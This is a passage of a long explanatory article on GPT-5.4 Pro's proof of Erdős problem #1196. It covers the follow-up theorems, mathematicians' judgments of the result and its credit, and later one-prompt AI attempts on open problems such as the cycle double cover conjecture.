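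Reporting every result doesn't remove this uncertainty if each problem gets only one attempt. In its later benchmark of open Erdős problems, Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. That prevents anyone from hiding failures, but a model with an 80 percent chance of solving a problem would still fail one time in five.

### Was the model lucky?

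Before Arb's runs, Tao had written in the thread that the AI was in some sense "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. He was comparing the von Mangoldt process with similar processes whose explicit weights contained awkward factors and so did not settle the conjecture.

Will Sawin evidently wrote the reply, since its writer mentions having written down ν and refers to Barreto, who also found the formula, by his first name. Sawin argued that the success of the von Mangoldt process was "not exactly luck", because its calculation never depends on how n factorizes. But he suspected that the model had needed some luck to find it, since AI systems had not yet done well enough on similar problems for him to expect them always to find such things. There was probably also more than one workable approach, given the other balanced weights that he and Tao discussed.

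After Tao described Arb's runs, another participant went further and argued that GPT could hardly have stumbled on a completely new approach without some motivation, because there are too many possible approaches for blind guessing to work. This participant also took the many workable variations in Arb's runs as a sign that the method was robust.

That argument counts against blind guessing, but a well-guided search can still need luck. A mathematician whose fifth sensible approach succeeds was not guessing blindly, but might easily have stopped after four. The ten repeat runs are better evidence of how much luck was needed. They suggest that GPT-5.4 Pro usually tried a random chain and usually made it work, so Price did not need an exceptionally lucky run to get a proof. Luck may have had more to do with which proof he got, since none of the ten repeat runs showed the von Mangoldt weights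 explicitly.

### An easier problem or a better model

Tao told Scientific American that the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that there had been "some kind of mental block". Earlier researchers had all begun with the same standard moves, and he thought they had taken "a slight wrong turn at move one". Arb's runs support his view, because the model found several natural ways to a solution once it started from random chains. The model's failure on Epoch AI's open problems also supports it, because it suggests that #1196 suited the model unusually well.

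A closely related problem, #858, was harder for GPT-5.4 Pro. It concerns sets that satisfy a weaker condition than primitivity, and Przemek Chojecki answered it using ideas from the solution of #1196. In the thread for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, the person who posted the solution, evidently Chojecki, reported that he could not do it in one prompt and had gone back and forth with several instances of the model, even though the main idea was available from the start.

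The problem looks "easier than expected" once someone has chosen the right opening. Lichtman and others had worked on it for years without choosing that opening, but the model chose it in almost every run. It is unclear whether this took a model as strong as GPT-5.4 Pro. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective about another Erdős result, argues that crediting a solution to a better model requires showing that earlier models could not have produced it. Otherwise, the cause might be a large number of attempts, an unusually easy problem or a better way of asking.

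One Hacker News reader took Price's result as proof of progress, arguing that people had already given all the Erdős problems to earlier models. Others replied that a model's answers vary from run to run, so an earlier model might have been capable of the proof without producing it. They were right to be cautious, since even GPT-5.4 Pro failed in two of Arb's runs. Nobody in the thread reports running an older model on #1196 ten times. Lichtman's earlier requests to researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't show whether an older model could have found the proof, since they seem to have concerned his own plan, which would have led a model away from the successful opening.

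### Whether the wording mattered

Several features of Price's prompt might have helped, including the ban on searching, the presentation of the problem as a test and the repeated call for creativity. Hacker News readers disagreed about which ones mattered. One thought the ban on searching was essential because the model might otherwise have concluded that nobody could solve the problem. Another objected that the model had been trained on text from the internet anyway. A third wondered whether the call for "creative and novel elements" had led it to an unconventional proof.

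Mathematicians who use other systems have similar impressions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs, on 67 problems. They thought it worked better when they added encouragement such as "You can do this". Gómez-Serrano told the magazine, "We don't know why." Their impression, like Price and Barreto's belief that a model does better if it thinks a problem is easy, comes from experience with many prompts, not a controlled comparison.

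Arb's runs could have helped to show whether Price's wording mattered, but the only detail Tao gives of Arb's prompt is that it asked the model not to search. If Arb reused Price's message, the runs show that his wording works well on this problem, but not whether other wording would work equally well. If Arb used little more than the bare question, they show that the model did not need Price's appeals to creativity. The best-supported explanation is that the problem was easier than believed and the model was able to exploit that, but the effect of the wording remains unknown.

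A proper test would change only the wording of the prompt. It would use one version of GPT-5.4 Pro, the same pasted statement and the same time limit, with internet access off. Some runs would get Price's full message, and others would get only the statement with a request for a proof or disproof. Other groups could each get the message with one feature removed, such as its presentation as a test. The statement needs as much care as the instructions, because any known results in what Price pasted could matter more than how the instructions were worded. Experts would have to grade the proofs without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the experimenters would have to publish every result.

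Such a test would also need many more than ten runs. If Price's wording succeeds 80 percent of the time and a plain request 50 percent, an experiment would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 55 minutes a run, all 80 runs would take about 73 hours of computing time, which is feasible. If Price's wording succeeds 90 percent of the time and the plain request 80 percent, the experiment would need about 200 runs of each. A harder problem might give clearer results, because the model already succeeds so often on #1196 that better wording can't raise its success rate much.

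The Hacker News readers' reruns of Price's prompt are only anecdotes by this standard, since none compared his wording with another. A model trained after April 2026 may also have learned the proof from its training data, and turning off internet access would not prevent that. A fair test therefore needs GPT-5.4 Pro or another model whose training data ends before Price's run.

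## Further theorems proved with the method

By 4 May 2026, three weeks after Price's run, he and seven co-authors had used the von Mangoldt process that GPT-5.4 Pro found, along with related random chains, to prove five other theorems about divisibility. According to Tao's blog post on their paper, three of the five had been open conjectures, and the other two were known results that now have shorter proofs.

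### The primes have the largest sum (#164)

Lichtman had already proved that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes, but he treated the odd primes one at a time and needed a separate argument for 2. Alexeev and colleagues deal with all the primes at once, using a process that stops at primes instead of at 1.

Most of the original moves can stay as they are. Only a prime power can move straight to 1, because each move divides the number by a prime power, so a number with at least two different prime factors, such as 12, keeps its original moves. From 8, the von Mangoldt process moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. The new process moves to 2 instead of 1, which raises the probability of 2 to 2/3. From 4, it always moves to 2.

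These redirected moves bring extra weight to the primes, so the authors have to check again that no number receives more than it sends out when every m sends out 1/(m log m). Write m as 2ˣ. The original moves deliver at most x/(x + ½) of the outflow at m, which leaves room for a further 1/(2x + 1). At a prime p, the redirected moves add

1/(2²p) + 1/(3²p²) + 1/(4²p³) + ...

of the outflow. For p = 2 this is about 0.164, and there is room for 0.333. For larger primes the room shrinks slowly, like 1/log p, while the addition shrinks like 1/p, so it always fits. The bound x/(x + ½) rests on an inequality for the zeta function, which is equivalent to the fact that 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + ... increases with s.

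The next step is to reverse the process. If P(n → m) is the probability of moving down from n to m, the reversed process moves up from m to n with probability

P(n → m) × (m log m)/(n log n).

For each m these probabilities sum to at most 1, because the inflow at m never exceeds the outflow. If they sum to less than 1, the path ends at m with the remaining probability.

The reversed process starts with mass 1/(p log p) at each prime p. No path climbs into a prime, so exactly that mass passes through p. If the mass passing through each number m smaller than a composite n is 1/(m log m), then n receives P(n → m)/(n log n) from each m. The probabilities of moving down from n add up to 1, so the total mass passing through n is exactly 1/(n log n). For example, 12 gets 28 percent of its mass from 3, 28 percent from 6 and 44 percent from 4.

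Each upward path is a divisibility chain, so it meets a primitive set A at most once. The total mass passing through the members of A is f(A), so f(A) cannot exceed the starting mass, which is the Erdős sum of the primes, about 1.6366. This bound has no error term and holds however small the members of A are.

The argument still works if only certain primes are allowed as factors. For example, a primitive set whose members have no prime factors other than 2 and 3 has a sum of at most 0.7213 + 0.3034 = 1.0247.

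### Sets of even numbers

A prime p is "Erdős-strong" if no primitive set of numbers whose smallest prime factor is p has a larger sum than p alone. Lichtman proved that the odd primes are Erdős-strong, but he handled 2 with a separate argument that did not settle whether it is Erdős-strong.

The new paper shows that no primitive set of even numbers has a sum above 1/(2 log 2), or 0.7213. Doubling every prime, which gives 4, 6, 10, 14 and so on, produces a sum of only about 0.53. The proof halves every member of the set and gives each resulting number n the weight 1/(n log 2n), which is twice the original term. It then reverses the original von Mangoldt process, starting with mass 1/log 2 at the number 1. This shows that the weights add up to at most 1/log 2, so the sum for the even numbers is at most 1/(2 log 2).

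### The Banks–Martin conjecture for odd primes

William Banks and Greg Martin proposed a more general statement in 2013. For a set of primes Q and a number k, they considered primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, all from Q. They conjectured that, among these, the set of all products of exactly k primes from Q has the largest sum. The case k = 1, with every prime allowed, is #164. Alexeev and colleagues write that people have long seen the conjecture as a "master theorem" for the subject.

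The conjecture is false in its original form. The sum over numbers with exactly k prime factors is smallest at k = 6, so the numbers with exactly seven prime factors form a primitive set with a larger sum than those with exactly six. Lichtman suggested that the conjecture might hold if Q contained only odd primes, and the new paper proves this.

Here the von Mangoldt process does not work directly, because it can jump over the numbers with exactly k prime factors. The proof therefore removes one prime at a time. The single-prime rule with weights v log p fails for numbers built from small primes. At a large power of 3, for example, the inflow would be about 4/3 of the outflow. The proof corrects this by multiplying each prime's weight by p/(p − 2), which is 3 for the prime 3, 5/3 for 5 and close to 1 for large primes. The inflow at a large power of 3 then falls to about 0.88 of the outflow.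 This proof cannot include the prime 2, because the factor would require division by zero.

This theorem gives another proof of #1196, though without a rate. Far enough out, numbers with fewer than k odd prime factors contribute almost nothing and can be ignored. Every other member of the set is a power of 2 times an odd number with at least k prime factors, so the members can be grouped by that power. Multiplying a set by 2ʲ divides its sum by at least 2ʲ, so the whole sum is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 times the sum for odd numbers with exactly k prime factors. Lichtman had shown that this last sum tends to ½ as k grows, which gives a bound of 1.

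As a corollary, the sums for odd numbers with exactly k prime factors never increase as k grows. In November, *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (Padhi, 2026) showed that they strictly decrease and are close to ½ + 0.156/2ᵏ for large k. When even numbers are included, the sums strictly increase from k = 6 onwards. Earlier work had located the minimum but had not ruled out later decreases.

Padhi does not use random chains or cite the eight-author paper. The proofs use a function in which each allowed prime p produces a singularity at p. The term from the point 2 determines whether the sums approach their limit from above or below. When all primes are allowed, there is a singularity at 2, and the sums approach their limit from below. When only the odd primes are allowed, the nearest singularity is at 3, and the sums approach from above. Padhi leaves open what happens for other sets of primes that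 include 2. Padhi developed and checked the proofs with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, and thanks Lichtman for guidance. Late checks found three errors in the stated numerical bounds, none of which affected a conclusion.

### Long divisibility chains (#1217)

The question about chains that led to #1196 is now problem #1217. Let A be a set, not necessarily primitive, for which the sum of 1/(a log a) over members up to y is about Δ log log y for arbitrarily large y. The new theorem shows that A contains an infinite divisibility chain with at least about Δ log log y members up to y, again for arbitrarily large y. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi had proved this with Δ/1.781 instead of Δ, and expected the bound in #1196 to remove the factor of 1.781.

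If no divisibility chain in a set has more than h members, the set splits into at most h primitive sets. By the bound for primitive sets, each of these has a sum of at most about 1 when its members are large enough, so the whole set has a sum of at most about h. A set with a large sum must therefore contain a long chain. This gives a finite chain of the desired length for each suitable y, but the chains for different values of y may be unrelated, and there is no obvious way to join them into a single infinite chain.

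The infinite chain comes from a path of the random process. The von Mangoldt process, run upwards from 1, passes through each n with probability ν(n), which is close to 1/(n log n), so on average it visits about Δ log log y members of A up to y. This average alone does not prove that the chain exists, because it could come from rare paths with a huge number of visits, and those paths could differ for different y. The proof rules this out by bounding the average of the square of the number of visits, using the fact that a path that reaches n has made at most as many moves as n has prime factors, which is usually about log log n. So, with positive probability, a single path makes nearly Δ log log y visits or more for infinitely many y, and the members of A on that path form the required chain.

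The theorem also assumes less about A than the 1966 conjecture, which required A to contain a substantial share of the numbers at every large scale. The new proof requires this only at infinitely many scales.

### The zeta process

In the thread on Bloom's page for #1196, Tao proved the same theorem with the zeta process, the version of the von Mangoldt process that uses random clocks. He had found this version in some of Arb's runs. As s rises, the process's random number Z(s) leaves each value n at a rate of log n.

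The clocks make it easy to count the moves in a path. The process moves at a rate of about 1/(s − 1), because that is roughly the average of log Z(s). Each time s − 1 doubles, the process makes log 2, or about 0.69, moves on average. A path down from a number of size y therefore takes about log log y moves, or about 5.4 for a 100-digit number. This matches a theorem of Hardy and Ramanujan that a typical number near y has about log log y prime factors.

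Tao also sketched how the process explains the sizes of those factors. When it divides a large n by q, the ratio log q/log n is close to uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each move therefore removes a random fraction of what is left of log n. The sizes of the removed pieces follow the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, and Patrick Billingsley had proved that the logarithms of a random number's prime factors follow it too. Tao's argument gives a weaker form of Billingsley's theorem, with a different way of averaging over the numbers.

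Probabilists such as Richard Arratia had studied Z(s) for one value of s at a time. Tao, who drew on a literature review by Google's Gemini, says the new step is to couple all these random numbers into one chain. In his blog post, he suggests a "developmental anatomy of integers", which would study how a number gains and loses prime factors over time.

### What the method has and has not reached

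Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky have carried several of the results over to polynomials over finite fields and to permutations. Chojecki's answer to #858 applies the method to a different kind of set. In these sets, one member may divide another unless every prime factor of the quotient is larger than the smaller member, so a set may contain both 6 and 12, but not both 2 and 6. The problem is to find how large the sum of 1/n can be for such a set of numbers up to N.

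According to the summary on Bloom's page for the problem, the flow in this case does not balance, because numbers above about N^0.28 send out more than they receive and smaller numbers do the opposite. The best set consists essentially of the numbers just before the flow crosses that threshold, and its sum is about 0.619 log N. The sum over all numbers up to N is about log N, so this set accounts for about 62 percent of it, while a primitive set's share shrinks to zero.

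The method cannot handle Problem #143, which relaxes the definition of a primitive set to allow real numbers. No whole-number multiple of one member may come within 1 of another member. For sets of whole numbers, this condition is the same as being primitive. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over such a set must still be finite.

For whole numbers, if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. The corresponding relation between real numbers lacks this property. For example, three times 10.3 is within 1 of 31, and 20 times 31 is 620, but no multiple of 10.3 is within 1 of 620. The sequence 10.3, 31, 620 would therefore be a chain that meets the permitted set {10.3, 620} twice, whereas every proof with random chains depends on a chain meeting the set at most once. Alexeev and colleagues see no other structure on which to build a useful chain or flow. *Erdős's integer dilation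 approximation problem and GCD graphs* (Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman, 2025) used a different technique to prove a weaker result, that the sum of 1/x over members up to N becomes negligible compared with log N.

The remaining theorem in the paper bounds the sum of 1/n over the members of a primitive set of whole numbers between y/x and y by a constant times log x/√(log log x). Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy proved this bound in 2004. The new proof uses an upward walk that multiplies by random prime powers, but it does not give the best constant for y = x, which Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi found in the 1960s.

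The error term in #1196 probably leaves more room for improvement. At x = 1,000,000, Sothanaphan's bound of 1 + γ/log x is about 1.042, while the numbers with exactly 20 prime factors, which start just above a million, have a sum of about 0.99998. Alexeev and colleagues think a much better bound may depend on the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they released the paper.

### Who did what

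The paper's disclosure of AI use separates the first proofs of these results from the versions in print:

| Result | Status before April 2026 | AI's part in the first proof by this method |
|---|---|---|
| #1196, primitive sets beyond x | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #1217, divisibility chains | Open | A "similar run" of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #164, the primes have the largest sum | Proved by Lichtman | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |
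| Banks–Martin for odd primes | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Sum of 1/n between y/x and y | Proved in 2004 | None stated |

The disclosure is most specific about #164, for which people supplied the downward process and suggested the two inequalities that keep the inflow below the outflow. For the Banks–Martin theorem and the prime 2, "assist" and "helped" could mean anything from checking a calculation to finding the main idea. The paper links to a chat only for #1196, so readers cannot judge the other cases for themselves. The disclosure also omits whether the prompt for #1217 mentioned the new method, a hint that would have made that problem much easier.

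The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, and the one for #1217 differs from the solution first posted on Bloom's site. That solution used a variant of the zeta process that adds one prime at a time, whereas the paper uses the von Mangoldt process. ChatGPT also searched the literature, proofread the text, wrote code for figures and ran numerical experiments that guided the proof of an inequality for the Banks–Martin theorem. Five of the paper's remarks, including the one about finite chains, developed from ChatGPT's suggestions, and the authors discarded several other suggestions.

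Boris Alexeev, listed in the paper as affiliated with OpenAI, used the company's coding agent Codex to produce Lean proofs of #164 and of the theorem about 2. Together with the proof from Math, Inc., these bring the number of main theorems checked in Lean to three of six, one more than Tao counted on 4 May. For the other three, including #1217 and the Banks–Martin theorem, readers have to rely on the authors' own checking.

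## How mathematicians judged the result and its credit

Lichtman, who had thought about the conjecture for seven years, gave the most generous verdict. Soon after Price posted the solution, Lichtman wrote on X that he considered it "a Book Proof of the result", Physics World reports. The term refers to "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. When Lichtman mentioned his view to Bloom, Bloom replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?"

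### Lichtman's reasons

He was doubtful at first. In More or Less' *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of a BBC radio programme about numbers, he recalled waking up to a message about an amateur with a candidate solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. After reading for about an hour, he was sure the proof was correct, and he found the idea "very nice". He thought the writing was poor, so the Book verdict applies to the idea.

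One reason for the verdict is that the proof takes only about a page to derive a 1966 conjecture from an old identity for the von Mangoldt function. Lichtman noted on X that the function's definition looks odd and unmotivated to students seeing it for the first time. Its weights look just as odd in this proof, but they encode the fact that every number has a unique prime factorization.

He also compared the proof with his own plan to track more and more prime factors. In the thread on Bloom's site, he wrote that it was "so satisfying" to see this "Gordian knot" cut.

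Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention", a phrase Castelvecchi quotes. Tao similarly told Scientific American that earlier researchers had made "a slight wrong turn at move one".

Lichtman and Tao differed on where earlier work had gone wrong. Lichtman thought it was the step from analysis to probability, which had seemed so natural that nobody noticed it was unnecessary. Tao thought earlier mathematicians had recorded too little about each number, mainly its size and largest prime factor. These views are compatible because, in the 1935 argument, the density of a number's family of multiples is the probability that a random whole number belongs to the family, and this probability depends only on the number's size and largest prime factor.

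### Tao's assessment

Tao suspected the problem had been easier than people believed, but he thought the solution had value beyond the problem. In the thread, he wrote that it showed Markov processes and the "anatomy of integers", the study of how whole numbers break up into primes, to be more closely connected than anyone had made explicit. The Decoder quotes him as saying this would be a "meaningful contribution" to the subject. He told Scientific American that the solution was "a nice achievement" and that its long-term significance was still undecided.

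He said this a little over a week after Price posted the solution. By early May the method had settled three more open conjectures, but all of them concerned primitive sets or divisibility chains. Beyond these topics, Tao had mostly sketched new proofs of known theorems. One was Dickman's theorem, which describes how many numbers have no large prime factors. His sketch proves it only for a particular way of averaging over the numbers. The connection will matter more if it leads to theorems about typical numbers that nobody could prove before.

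Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was less enthusiastic. He told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the AI solutions to Erdős problems in the months before it. Litt criticises the hype about AI in mathematics, but he thinks the sceptics are wrong about its potential. He is puzzled that the models were not already making big discoveries, given their mathematical knowledge and reasoning ability.

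Quanta Magazine gives the description "first historically significant proof" from an AI model to a different result, which OpenAI announced on 20 May. An unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The magazine cites the depth of the problem, the use of ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and how quickly related techniques solved other problems. The proof of #1196 also led quickly to further results, but its ideas came from more closely related areas of mathematics and its subject is narrower.

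### Original or only clever

Every ingredient of the proof existed by 1966, the year of the conjecture. The identity for the von Mangoldt function and Mertens' theorem date from the nineteenth century. Yamamoto and Meshalkin published their work on the LYM inequality in 1954 and 1963, and Lubell published his random-chain proof in 1966. Alexeev and colleagues say that one can view their arguments as generalisations of Lubell's.

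Number theory also has precursors, including the chain implicit in the 1935 argument. In the thread, Tao pointed to another, the Ramaré identity, which helps number theorists study certain functions over short intervals. The identity corresponds to removing one of a number's distinct prime factors, chosen uniformly at random. Tao said such processes seem to be "secretly present" in much of the literature on analytic number theory.

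The case for novelty, however, rests on the combination of these ingredients, which nobody had used together on primitive sets before April 2026. Lichtman's result on L-primitive sets had already shown specialists that the usual first step could not reach 1. Alexeev and colleagues write that, in retrospect, this result helps explain why switching to a different chain is useful, but Lichtman kept to the old approach. He knew the standard tools and the limits of the old method, so if he did not make the switch, it was not obvious.

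Whether a new combination of old tools counts as original depends partly on how the word is defined. Lichtman praised the proof but later said he would call it "clever" rather than "original". A commenter in an online discussion defended the distinction, arguing that mathematicians also invent definitions and formalisms, and that "original" should mean work that introduces new concepts. Price's run does not meet that standard, since the function and inequality were already familiar and people supplied the general framework afterwards.

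The repeat runs by Arb Research come closer to meeting the commenter's definition of an original idea. Some of them contained the random clocks behind the zeta process, and Tao credited the new step in that process to the AI proofs "together with subsequent human analysis". By that definition, the best candidate for an original idea from GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore in proofs that received much less attention than Price's.

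Joshua Zelinsky, summarising the result on Reddit's mathematics forum, argued that the proof went in a different direction from the literature, and that the model had neither made small changes to known work nor found most of the answer in an obscure paper. Zelinsky expected parts of the proof to inspire others. Zelinsky dislikes words such as "stunning" in headlines but thought "stunning" would not be unreasonable here.

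This argument has held up well, because the other theorems by Alexeev and colleagues followed within three weeks. Those theorems show that the idea was fruitful, which is easier to test than whether it was original. Lichtman told Scientific American that he had sensed since graduate school that these problems belonged together, and that the new method confirmed this.

### Was it a good problem to solve?

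Experts had warned before April that Erdős problems are a poor measure of AI's mathematical ability because they vary so much in difficulty and importance. A speaker on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* pointed out that some are famous, while others may never have had a serious attempt. On the same programme, Litt said he knew of about three Erdős problems that AI had solved fully autonomously. He hoped the tools would soon help with questions that people had put effort into.

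In his blog post on the paper, Tao calls problem #1196 one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets. Lichtman had consulted Andrew Granville, Kannan Soundararajan and Jacob Fox about it, as well as Pomerance and Maynard, and he wrote that obscurity did not explain why it had stayed open. But only a few people had published partial results, and most of the recent ones came from Lichtman and his collaborators. Good mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, though far fewer than have failed to solve the most famous conjectures.

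One online commenter had a different complaint, about the people who might otherwise have solved these problems. The commenter argued that Erdős meant the problems as small conjectures that could lead people into serious number theory and bring the solver a little money and fame. The commenter thought companies were ruining something valuable by running AI through the whole list to prove that their models can do mathematics.

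Lichtman's own career lends this complaint some support. He came across #164 as an undergraduate, worked on it for four years against his mentors' advice, and says he loved every minute. A student who can get the answer in 80 minutes has less reason to spend four years looking for it. But the problems also attracted Barreto, an undergraduate, and Price, who had no route into research. They relied on AI and probably learned less number theory than Lichtman did.

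The commenter also claimed that solving an Erdős problem does little to advance mathematics. That may be true of many of them, but the proof of #1196 gave specialists a method they immediately used on other problems.

David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about science, objects to the idea that mathematics consists of producing theorems. According to Physics World, he argues that mathematicians may gain less from AI proofs checked in Lean because people cannot always read them. This worry does not apply well to #1196, because Lichtman understood the argument before the Lean version existed, and the short proof that he and others extracted made the later theorems possible.

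### Ties to AI companies

Some online commenters distrusted the praise because of who was giving it. Lichtman is involved with Math, Inc., the start-up whose system produced the Lean proof, and the company's website features a conversation with Tao. One commenter wanted an ethics commission to investigate both men. Someone asked what the conflict was, and the reply was that an interest in promoting AI is at odds with research integrity, even in small matters such as calling this a proof from The Book.

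Another commenter replied that Bloom, too, had called it a Book proof. Bloom's opinion is useful evidence because he had publicly accused OpenAI of misrepresentation in October 2025. But Bloom was responding to Lichtman's opinion, and he wrote "perhaps" and ended with a question mark.

Alexeev and Barreto, two of the paper's other authors, have ties to OpenAI, which made the model. The paper's acknowledgements describe the use of AI in detail and list Tao's funding, but do not discuss the authors' ties to AI companies.

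The Lean check settles whether the theorem is true, but these ties could affect how warmly people describe the proof. Lichtman also criticised the model's writing, so his comments do not read like advertising. Litt's verdict was more restrained, but it is compatible with Lichtman's, because Lichtman was praising the elegance of the argument and Litt was saying how much the result interested him.

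### Who solved the problem?

Scientific American ran the headline "An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI". The article itself was more careful, referring to the question Price "solved—or prompted ChatGPT to solve". In *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, a Spectator article, Bhattacharya wrote that Price had done what many mathematicians never manage, and called it a story of "the outsider beating the insiders". BBC Mundo credited an amateur in its headline and artificial intelligence in the article.

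The headlines give Price too much credit for the mathematics. The model found the argument, Barreto saw that it deserved attention, and Lichtman, Tao and others worked out what it meant. Price did not supply the idea and could not tell whether the answer was right. Eight of Arb's ten runs also produced a claimed proof, so other people with the same subscription could probably have got one by asking. Still, Price is the first person known to have given GPT-5.4 Pro the plain question, and he made the answer public.

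Bloom's site credits the solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, names Price in brackets as the person who prompted it, and also lists him under "Additional thanks". For #205, the site credited the proof to Barreto and Price. Crediting the model for #1196 fits a proof that came from a single prompt.

Price is one of the paper's eight authors. They are listed alphabetically, as is usual in mathematics, so the order does not indicate how much he contributed. GPT-5.4 Pro is not an author, but the authors write in the abstract that its output suggested the method. They do not specify who did which part of the human work, so the paper does not show what Price contributed after the run. In his blog post, Tao attributes the first solution to "an autonomous AI query (by the fifth author)", meaning Price.

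Some of the credit goes to people who are not authors. Footnotes credit Sawin and Lowther for their work on the balanced weight, and Arb for the runs that contained the zeta process. The authors also thank Bloom for the website where participants first shared many of the key ideas. A participant who had ChatGPT draw a poster about the result called it "The Glorious One plus Eight", presumably counting the model separately from its eight human co-workers.

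Price said on More or Less that he "came up with a clever prompt" and then passed the solution to another version of the model, which could find no errors, before sending it to Barreto. In this account, the prompt is the only part of the solution he takes credit for. He said he had been trying these problems without expecting anything to come of it, and that he found the attention strange but was happy about it.

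The programme also asked Lichtman whether he was upset that a chatbot had found the proof first. He said he had immediately been happy and had started work on related problems. He explained that mathematicians want to know whether something is true, and that nobody would ask whether he was upset if a colleague had found the proof. He limited this to "certain problems", where what matters is having the answer, however it is found.

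Charlotte McDonald, who presented the episode, concluded that mathematics will always need mathematicians because the public cannot make sense of AI's output. On 13 April, Price had a correct proof that he could not judge, which illustrates her point, though one case cannot show that it will always hold. Lichtman spoke only about the present, saying that in 2026 AI could offer intuitions as "a trusted colleague" might. He compared it to someone down the hall with crazy ideas, some of which now work.

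## One-prompt attempts on other open problems since April 2026

Five weeks after Price's run, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, also in one shot. It found an infinite family of point arrangements with more pairs exactly one unit apart than square grids, which mathematicians had long believed were close to optimal. The improvement is by a power of the number of points. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The result is less useful than #1196 for judging prompts because nobody outside the company could give that model the same question. In July OpenAI published a proof and the prompt that led to it.

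### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. A cycle double cover is a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice. The corners and edges of a tetrahedron form a graph, and its four triangular faces give a cycle double cover because each edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. No loop contains a bridge, so a graph with a bridge has no double cover. In the 1970s several mathematicians conjectured that every graph without a bridge has one.

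OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows that the conjecture is true. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the argument in just under an hour with 64 agents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that eight loops are always enough, presumably meaning eight sets, each made of loops that share no edges. Eight single loops are not always enough, because in a string of 100 triangles, each touching the next at one corner, the triangles are the only loops, and a double cover needs each of them twice.

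OpenAI released its prompt as *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. It is nearly 700 words long, compared with 50 for Price's instructions, and about half of it covers how the model should organise the search.

| | Price, #1196 | OpenAI, cycle double cover |
|---|---|---|
| Answer requested | A full proof or disproof | A proof, on the assumption that one exists |
| Partial results | Ruled out by the word "full" | Ruled out by a list, including special kinds of graph and reductions to unproved conjectures |
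| Web search | None | For background, but not for a solution |
| Encouragement | A call for creative and novel elements | At least eight hours before giving up |
| Division of work | No instructions | Up to 64 agents, most of them not told which approach looks best |
| Checking | No instructions | Adversarial agents with a list of likely errors |
| Time taken | 80 minutes | Just under an hour |

Both prompts were written to keep the model from dismissing the problem as too hard. Price did not mention that the problem was open, while OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof existed and forbade it to answer that the conjecture was open. OpenAI's approach is riskier because, if the conjecture had been false, the prompt would have kept the agents looking for a proof that did not exist. Price's prompt left the model free to try to disprove the conjecture instead.

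OpenAI's prompt also contains contradictory instructions. If no complete proof survives checking, the model is supposed to return the strongest rigorously proved result and the remaining gap, but an instruction two paragraphs later rules out returning any partial result.

Whoever wrote the prompt knew how attempts on this conjecture go wrong. It lists errors such as closed paths that repeat an edge and so are not loops, reductions that create new bridges, and arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. It also suggests broad approaches, such as flows and embeddings. None of this reveals the proof, but it is mathematical help that Price's instructions lacked. Both cases count as "one prompt" despite very different human input.

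Parts of the text look like a template. It starts with the heading "Current task statement" and includes a ban on searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", although the task is not a benchmark. So OpenAI had probably used similar prompts on other problems. Bloom said at the time that AI companies were attempting many open problems at once and reporting only the successes.

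Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. Bloom's reading of the proof somewhat supports the idea that effort mattered. He called the proof short and elementary, and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that people had tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and moved on, whereas the AI "keeps trying small variations".

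But the model may have persisted without being told to. GPT-5.4 Pro went through many dead ends on #1196 with no instruction about time, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed less than one of its eight hours. OpenAI has not published runs with a shorter prompt for comparison.

Bloom also criticised OpenAI's paper for leaving out earlier work, including a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger. He traced the main ideas at least as far back as that paper and assumed that such work had strongly influenced the proof.

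### Problem #119 and Wang's workflow

Erdős problem #119 shows why a prompt may need to state which results would not be enough. The problem concerns an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. Mₙ is the largest product that can be obtained by multiplying the distances from a single point on the circle to each of the first n points in the sequence. If those n points are evenly spaced, Mₙ is only 2. But no sequence can stay evenly spaced as it grows, because each new point must go into a gap between the old ones.

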